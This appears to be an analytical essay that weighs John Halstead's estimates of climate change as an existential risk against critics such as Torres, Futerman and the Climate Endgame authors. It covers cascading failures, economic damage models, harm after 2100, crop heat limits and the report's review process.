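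The AI figure of 4 per cent, by far the largest in the table, comes from an old survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2017. Halstead also cited two forecasts of when very capable AI would arrive, 2042 from Metaculus users and 2040 from a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Neither forecast gives a chance of extinction, so the 4 per cent rests on the survey alone. A forum user asked how Halstead had got from the wording of the Metaculus question to AI that beats humans "at all relevant tasks". He replied that he had thought this was what artificial general intelligence meant.

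A reader who thought the risk from AI a hundred times smaller would get 3.2 million expected deaths, which is in the same range as the climate deaths that Torres and Balwit both expect. So whether longtermists rank climate change too low for people alive today is largely a question about AI and biology, which readers can't answer from Halstead's hundreds of pages on climate science.

### Torres and the "rosy picture"

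In November 2022, Torres responded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to MacAskill's book and Halstead's work. Torres wrote that nobody could read the literature by Halstead, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and others "without coming away with a rosy picture of the climate crisis". In its newsletter, the Bulletin labelled the article as opinion and presented it as a warning against denying that climate change is an existential threat.

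Halstead's estimates are more relevant to this version of the charge than to the Aeon essay. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres had tentatively agreed that climate change probably isn't an existential risk as longtermists define it. Torres could still consistently call it one under a broader definition, but anyone who says that warming is likely to cause extinction has to answer Halstead's evidence.

A commenter on the article thought that Torres's own sources contradicted the word "rosy". The commenter quoted Halstead's statement that climate change is one of the most important problems in the world, and a warning from 80,000 Hours that it could "put millions into poverty". A third source, a forum post, predicted hunger, refugee crises and many deaths. The commenter thought a fairer complaint might be that effective altruists spend too much time asking whether climate change is an existential risk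 and too little on harms that everyone accepts. The forum post's title, "Climate Change Is, In General, Not An Existential Risk", reflects that focus.

"Rosy" fits the average in Halstead's summary but is a poor description of what he says about poorer countries. He expects average income per person to rise by several hundred per cent this century despite warming, and he reports that 4°C of warming would do damage equal to about 5 per cent of world output. Torres had objected to this kind of average when Bostrom used it. But Halstead adds that many poorer countries have never had sustained growth, and that climate change may leave a significant share of them worse off than they are today. He says people have a clear moral responsibility not to impose this harm.

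Torres's criticism of MacAskill's book also leaves out context. Torres found an "insouciant" attitude in MacAskill's remark that it is hard to see how even 7 to 10°C of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes a longer passage in which MacAskill first writes that such warming would do enormous harm to tropical countries, and that this would be "a colossal injustice" because they have contributed least to the problem. He didn't treat the suffering as trivial, though he might still be wrong about collapse, and several scientists told Torres that he was wrong about farming in extreme heat.

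Some readers missed the distinction. The blog post *Longtermists are an existential risk* interpreted MacAskill as saying that 15°C of warming would be "acceptable", when he had said only that farming could survive it. One expert who had reviewed the book's account of emissions used Covid-19 to explain the difference. The pandemic killed millions of people without coming close to ending civilisation, and saying so does not make light of it.

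The most bitter part of the dispute was over MacAskill's acknowledgements. He thanked 30 scientists and a research group for advice on climate change, and Torres reported that five of the experts he named had never been consulted. MacAskill's team had told the Bulletin before publication that this was false. They said four of the five had given advice, while the fifth had been too busy and was thanked by mistake. The Bulletin kept the claim, added an editor's note giving the other side, and repeated the claim on Twitter. Halstead asked for a correction and an apology, but the Bulletin declined, saying the note gave readers balance.

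If the team's account is right, one acknowledgement was wrong and the accusation about the other four was unfounded. An editor's note does little to correct the story for people who hear it elsewhere. Three months later, a commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *Is our future to be decided by the people most isolated from reality?* (2023) repeated the claim about all five scientists without mentioning the denial. Torres said they had written to every scientist thanked, but one, Peter Watson, said he had not heard from Torres. This dispute does not affect the odds of extinction. MacAskill had written that his advisers did not necessarily agree with him, so even an accurate list would not have shown that they endorsed his conclusions.

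### Harms that last without ending the future

Some critics accept that extinction is unlikely but argue that longtermists should worry more about the climate. *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* points out that longtermists already fear lasting harms short of extinction, such as a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Climate change could also make life worse for a very long time. Halstead himself expects the sea to rise by about 10 metres over 10,000 years and notes that CO₂ would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels.

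Nir adds an argument from moral uncertainty, the idea that people should give some weight to moral theories they doubt. Many longtermists hold that improving the life of someone who will exist is as good as creating an extra happy person, if both add the same amount of wellbeing. Others think the first matters more. Nir argues that even people who reject this second view should give it some weight, as leading longtermists recommend in other cases. Harm to future people would then count for more than an equal loss of wellbeing from people never being born.

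This comes closer to answering Torres than Halstead's estimate does, because it gives longtermists a reason to care about suffering that humanity survives. But it may not change their ranking. One commenter replied that the harm would probably last much less than a thousand years, while humanity and its descendants could live for billions. Nir thought the harm would last much longer. Yet even 100,000 years is only 0.01 per cent of a billion years, so the comparison to a stubbed toe still applies on the largest scales.

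The philosopher Alice Crary objects to weighing harms from an impartial distance. She thinks this abstract standpoint draws attention away from the political and economic arrangements that cause suffering and environmental damage. Torres makes a related complaint about fairness, that rich countries have created nearly all of today's extinction risk and imposed it on people who never agreed to it.

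Halstead and MacAskill both say that climate change is unjust to the poor. They treat this injustice mainly as a reason to cut emissions and help poor countries develop, and compare that work with other ways of doing good. A defender could reply that political reform belongs in the comparison too, and should receive money if it works. Crary's objection is harder to answer, because someone who has wronged another person owes them something even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

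## Objections to Halstead's risk estimate and the replies

Many who questioned Halstead's figures share his concern with existential risk and dispute only how he measured it. Most of their objections appear in the comments on *Climate Change & Longtermism*, the forum version of his summary, where he answered many of them. The objections concern his estimates of both direct risk (at most about 1 in 100,000) and indirect risk (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000).

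The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the best-known longtermist estimate of the danger, Ord's 1 in 1,000, is far too high rather than too low. He used Halstead's report as evidence for this in a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*.

### Cascading failures

Gideon Futerman, who studies existential risk, objected that the report never mentions cascading risk, in which one failure sets off others across connected systems such as food, trade and government. He also criticized Halstead for citing none of three recent papers on climate change and global catastrophe, by Beard and colleagues (2021), Richards and colleagues (2021) and Kemp and colleagues (2022).

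Halstead replied that he had read the papers and answered many of their points in different chapters without naming the papers. The third paper had come out only a couple of weeks before his report. He didn't think a discussion of cascades would change his conclusions, because every possible harm is either direct or indirect and he had assessed both. A commenter using the name A.C. Skraeling answered that one could also sort risks by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters. Halstead said this would work too, as long as he got the risk right for each group.

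That is true, but it is hard to get each group right when disasters make one another more likely. Suppose a global food crisis and a breakdown of world trade each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year. If they are unrelated, both happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If a food crisis brings down trade one time in five, both happen about once in 500 years. Halstead follows some chains of this kind, such as failed harvests that lead to civil war and then to war between states, but mostly one at a time.

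He asked Futerman for a concrete scenario that the report had missed. Futerman offered this one:

1. Countries adapt to warming with physical defences and new farming methods, which are fragile because people have little experience with them. Farming concentrates in the regions that warming harms least.
2. A disaster strikes one or more of these farming hubs. Governments divert money to the emergency and struggle to maintain their defences.
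3. Unrest spreads, and a mid-sized economy almost completely collapses.
4. An engineered pandemic, more likely because climate change has produced more people who want to kill everyone, kills 1 per cent of the world's population during a major drought. The world economy collapses, and a war over water draws in the major powers.
5. India's government fails to relieve a famine in a Muslim-majority region. Police massacre protesters, a rebellion follows and the government falls.
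6. A major economy defaults on its debts. China cuts off the source of the Brahmaputra river, and the dispute with India ends in the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Nobody can now afford to maintain the defences against the climate, and the damage grows.

Futerman's story did not go as far as permanent collapse. He said it was probably not the most plausible story, but there were thousands of others. Halstead did not respond to it in the thread, which another commenter found worrying.

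The scenario supplies a causal path, although an engineered pandemic and a nuclear weapon do much of the damage in it. A long chain of events is also unlikely to happen in full. If each of the six steps had a 1 in 5 chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six would be about 1 in 16,000. Futerman's best reply is that there could be many such chains. A hundred separate chains with those odds would add up to a chance of about 1 in 160, and nobody knows how many chains there are or how likely each one is.

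Halstead and Futerman also disagreed about the burden of proof. Halstead thought it reasonable to ask a critic what the report had left out. Futerman thought that a report of more than 400 pages should have dealt with ideas common in the field, instead of leaving him to work them out in a weekend comment. He later argued that it takes more evidence to claim that something will not contribute to an existential catastrophe than to claim that it plausibly could. That is a sensible rule for choosing what to study, but it can't produce a probability, because many things could plausibly contribute.

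Halstead thought the argument proved too much, because if bad harvests and heatwaves could cause global collapse, then so could underpriced water or antibiotic resistance, and the poorer world of the 1920s should have been in even greater danger. Futerman answered that today's tightly connected economy is new. If the chance of a cascade were 5 per cent per century, there would be a 98 per cent chance of forty years without one, so the lack of a cascade so far is weak evidence that the risk is low.

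When Halstead asked for a number, Futerman estimated, with little confidence, that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to existential risk. Halstead's upper figure for indirect risk, 0.1 per cent, falls inside that range. They therefore disagree less than their argument suggests, and much more about Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000 than about his upper figure.

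Halstead's best guess also depends on the assumption that most existential risk comes from AI, biology and technologies that nobody has foreseen. He did not defend this assumption. When Futerman questioned it, Halstead said that he shared Ord's view and added, "I largely take it as given." Futerman replied that the assumption suits a single disaster that kills nearly everyone, but that if civilisation collapsed first, smaller disasters could kill the survivors and a hotter climate would make it harder to recover. Halstead agrees about recovery but considers the effect small at the levels of warming he expects.

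### *Climate Endgame* and the worst cases

The most prominent of the papers Halstead did not cite is *Climate Endgame*, which Luke Kemp and ten co-authors published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They argue that researchers have neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change, including global collapse and human extinction, and propose a programme for studying these outcomes. One co-author, Goodwin Gibbins, also reviewed Halstead's report.

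Another of Halstead's reviewers, Matthew Burgess, and two colleagues replied in the same journal that climate research already focuses too much on implausibly high emissions. Kemp and his colleagues responded that extreme risk could also come from societies being more fragile than expected, not only from very high emissions.

Halstead thinks much of *Climate Endgame* is wrong, and on the forum he listed errors that peer reviewers had missed. The paper gives an 18 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. It cites the IPCC, which puts the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C and the very likely range at 2 to 5°C. If those ranges leave equal chances at each end, the chance of more than 4°C is about 17 per cent and the chance of more than 5°C is about 5 per cent. The chance of more than 4.5°C must lie between the two, so 18 per cent is too high.

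His other example is less damaging. Kemp and his colleagues wrote that faster economic growth could make RCP8.5 "35% more likely". The study they cited found a greater than 35 per cent chance that emissions would exceed that pathway. The citation is wrong, but the correct version is more alarming. Halstead rejects the study's estimate because he considers RCP8.5 very unlikely.

Halstead also disputes a claim in related work by Jehn and colleagues that researchers severely neglect warming of 3°C or more. He points out that nearly every chart in the IPCC's report on impacts includes warming of about 4.4°C. This is a good answer for crops and floods, which scientists have studied one at a time, but a weaker one for several disasters at once or for the little-studied steps from warming to a major war.

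### How much warming would cost

Economists estimate the damage from warming in two main ways. Some add up losses in separate sectors, such as farming, health and energy. Others use statistics to estimate the effect on the whole economy directly, for example by comparing a country's hot years with its average years. For 4°C of warming, the six sector-based models that Halstead compares give losses of about 2 to 6 per cent of world output. The best-known statistical study, by Burke and colleagues in 2015, gives about 23 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of a 60 per cent loss.

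Halstead trusts the sector-based models more than the statistical ones. He argues that the statistical results change greatly with the choice of model, depend on questionable assumptions and leave out several important harms. A hot year also differs from a hotter climate. Farmers who lose a crop in one hot summer might plant something else if every summer were hot. However, slow changes such as rising seas don't show up in yearly weather.

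The six models Halstead prefers also have serious gaps. None includes tipping points or indirect effects such as war, and only two count the value of lives lost. Halstead accepts that such models are likely to underestimate losses. He favours one by Takakura and colleagues, which covers many sectors and finds a loss of about 6 per cent at 4°C. One of his reviewers, the economist Daniel Bressler, may have disagreed with his treatment of Burke and colleagues, though Halstead wasn't sure.

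All these losses are relative to a future without climate change, so their meaning depends on how much the economy would otherwise grow. Here is what they would do to average income in 2100 on two assumptions about growth:

| Loss from 4°C of warming | If income would otherwise rise 300 per cent | If income would otherwise rise 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 280 per cent above today | 14 per cent above today |
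| 23 per cent | 208 per cent above today | 8 per cent below today |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent above today | 52 per cent below today |

If growth is strong, people would on average be richer than today even in the worst case, but if growth is weak, the result depends heavily on which method is right. The weak-growth column may apply better to poor countries that have never had sustained growth.

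Newer statistical estimates are also high. In 2024 the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by 12 per cent. The same year, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz projected in Nature that the world was already committed to a 19 per cent loss of income by mid-century. They retracted the paper in December 2025, after other researchers found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. Excluding Uzbekistan lowered the projected loss in 2100 under very high emissions from 62 to 23 per cent, close to what Burke and colleagues had found a decade earlier.

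The retraction supports Halstead's complaint that these results are unstable, but the corrected figure is still more than four times his 5 per cent. His estimate of the risk of direct extinction doesn't use either number. Economic damage matters more for the indirect risk, because poverty makes civil war more likely. A reader who trusts the statistical studies should therefore raise the estimate of indirect risk.

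### Harm after 2100

A commenter named Karthik argued that longtermists especially should count climate harm after 2100. He said that economic models either discount later harm or leave it out. Estimates of the total cost of emissions also vary greatly with the weight economists give to the future, which suggests that much of the damage comes late.

Karthik objected that the model by Takakura and colleagues stops at 2100. Halstead replied that the model doesn't discount future harm, but later accepted that he had misread Karthik's objection. He also said that the model was still useful, because a collapse before 2100 would show up in it, and that nobody could build a useful model that ran for a million years. He added that if this is the most important century in history, the effects of climate change in this century matter most.

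Karthik gave two convincing replies. The first was that a model could run for 500 years instead. The second was that the argument about the most important century has a gap. If AI and engineered pandemics are what make this century so important, and climate change affects neither, then this century's climate damage deserves no special weight.

Another commenter offered Halstead a better defence. If the world economy keeps growing by 3 per cent a year, it will produce about a quadrillion dollars a year by 2100, roughly ten times as much as in 2022, and the world could afford to remove CO₂ from the air. But a third commenter noted that this defence works only if nothing else goes badly wrong, which longtermists think is possible.

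How much the later harm matters depends on how long humanity lasts. Suppose that warming made everyone's life 1 per cent worse for 10,000 years. With a steady population, this would be as bad as losing 100 years of humanity's future. If humanity would otherwise survive for a billion years, that loss is as bad as a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction, a hundredth of Halstead's figure for direct risk. If humanity would survive for only a million years, it is as bad as a 1 in 10,000 chance, ten times Halstead's figure. Karthik's objection shows that the probability of extinction may be a poor measure of how much climate change harms the future. It doesn't change that probability, since Halstead's calculation of direct risk already covers all future centuries.

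### Farming in extreme heat

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that even with 15°C of warming, the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Halstead found no systematic study of the question and made a rough calculation himself. He assumed that major crops die at 40°C, slightly below the 42 to 47°C in published studies. He then asked how much the world would have to warm before ten cities passed that limit for more than eight months of the year, which would leave too little time to grow most major crops:

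| City | Global warming needed |
|---|---|
| Kochi | 9°C |
| Málaga, Houston, New Delhi | 10°C |
| Guangzhou | 11°C |
| Calgary | 15°C |
| Edinburgh, Moscow | 20°C |
| Yakutsk | 30°C |
| Shenyang | 31°C |

At 15°C, five of the ten cities would be past the limit and Calgary would be reaching it, so this calculation gives little support to the phrase "most regions". Halstead also contradicts it later in the report when he says that crops in the major food-producing regions would survive 10°C of warming, since by his own figures farming in India would be failing by then.

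Some of Halstead's figures for colder places look too high. Calgary and Shenyang would each need 31°C of local warming to pass the limit, which he converts into 15°C of global warming for Calgary but 31°C for Shenyang. Land usually warms faster than the world as a whole. If Shenyang warmed at the rate he assumes for Houston, it would pass the limit at about 21°C of global warming. That is about 10°C below his figure, and he had not expected any of his figures to be wrong by more than 6°C.

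Crops also stop producing much food well before they die. Halstead reports that wheat stops forming new leaves above 28°C. Above 35°C, wheat, rice and many other plants begin to lose more to photorespiration, a wasteful side reaction, than they gain from photosynthesis. His calculation leaves out drought, pests and the effect of heat on farm workers. It also assumes that farmers can move their crops to the cooler months, although 3°C of local warming would be enough to bring lethal summer heat to Guangzhou.

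The limited modelling available suggests that 6°C of warming would cut crop yields by 20 to 50 per cent. Halstead expects better technology to more than make up for this, since warming on that scale would take a long time. Keith Wiebe, a food researcher who reviewed the report, disagreed with some of Halstead's claims about farming under extreme warming. Halstead acknowledged this on the forum but didn't say which claims. The disagreement matters because Halstead relies on a 2015 study led by Wiebe when he predicts that yields will rise by more than half by 2050.

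Bad harvests in several countries at once are a more likely danger than 15°C of warming. Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that maize production falls by more than 10 per cent in all four of the largest producers in the same year. They put this chance at almost zero today and 86 per cent a year at 4°C of warming, if nobody breeds more heat-tolerant maize.

Halstead answers that yields may double over the next 80 years, so even a 20 per cent fall would leave them well above today's. If the population grew by a quarter, there would be 28 per cent more food per person than now. But if yields rose by only 25 per cent, the same fall and population growth would leave 20 per cent less food per person than now. Even if yields doubled, a sudden shortage would raise prices, and the poorest people would go hungry first.

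None of this raises Halstead's estimate of the risk of direct extinction, because one of his calculations already assumes that nobody would survive 10°C of warming. But it makes MacAskill's sentence a poor guide to how people would eat in a world that warm, and strengthens the case that failed harvests could lead to war.

### Who checked the report

Halstead thanks 19 reviewers, including climate scientists, economists and a specialist in civil conflict. He paid the experts from outside effective altruism, and said they had reviewed his work in depth. Most of them read only the sections on their own subjects, and he accepted the vast majority of the changes they proposed. But Halstead decided himself whether to publish, and did not need their approval.

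Futerman asked whether anyone had reviewed the method as a whole. Halstead replied that it had been reviewed, and that many people had looked at the full report and could have raised problems. Peter Watson, a climate scientist at Bristol, said he had checked certain parts of the physical science about as carefully as he would for a journal and thought the report captured them well, but he had not really reviewed the method and couldn't vouch for the rest as an expert. Reviewers like Watson can support Halstead's account of how the climate behaves, but listing them as reviewers is no evidence for his estimate of the risk from war.

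Futerman also asked Halstead to publish the reviewers' comments, as the IPCC does. Halstead had already asked a couple of reviewers but had not received an answer, and said he would ask the others. He defended the lack of formal peer review by pointing to weak papers that had passed it, including the "Hothouse Earth" paper. Those papers show that peer review often fails, but an author who chooses his own reviewers and makes the final decision has even fewer checks.

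Readers of *Climate Change & Longtermism* found mistakes that the reviewers had missed. One noticed that Halstead's figure of 1 trillion tonnes of carbon in permafrost covers only the top three metres of soil, while the paper he cites gives a total of 1.7 to 2 trillion tonnes. Another objected to his description of 67°C as the threshold for a moist greenhouse. This reader argued that 67°C is roughly how hot the planet would be after the change, and that the point of no return might come after only 10°C of warming, which would make Ord's estimate reasonable.

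Halstead agreed that the passage needed revision but still thought Ord's estimate was too high. The correction has little effect on Halstead's own estimate because he already assumes a 1 in 10 chance of a moist or runaway greenhouse if people burn all the recoverable fuel. The resulting risk would match Ord's estimate only if the chance of burning all that fuel were about 1 in 100, and Halstead puts that chance at 1 in 500,000.
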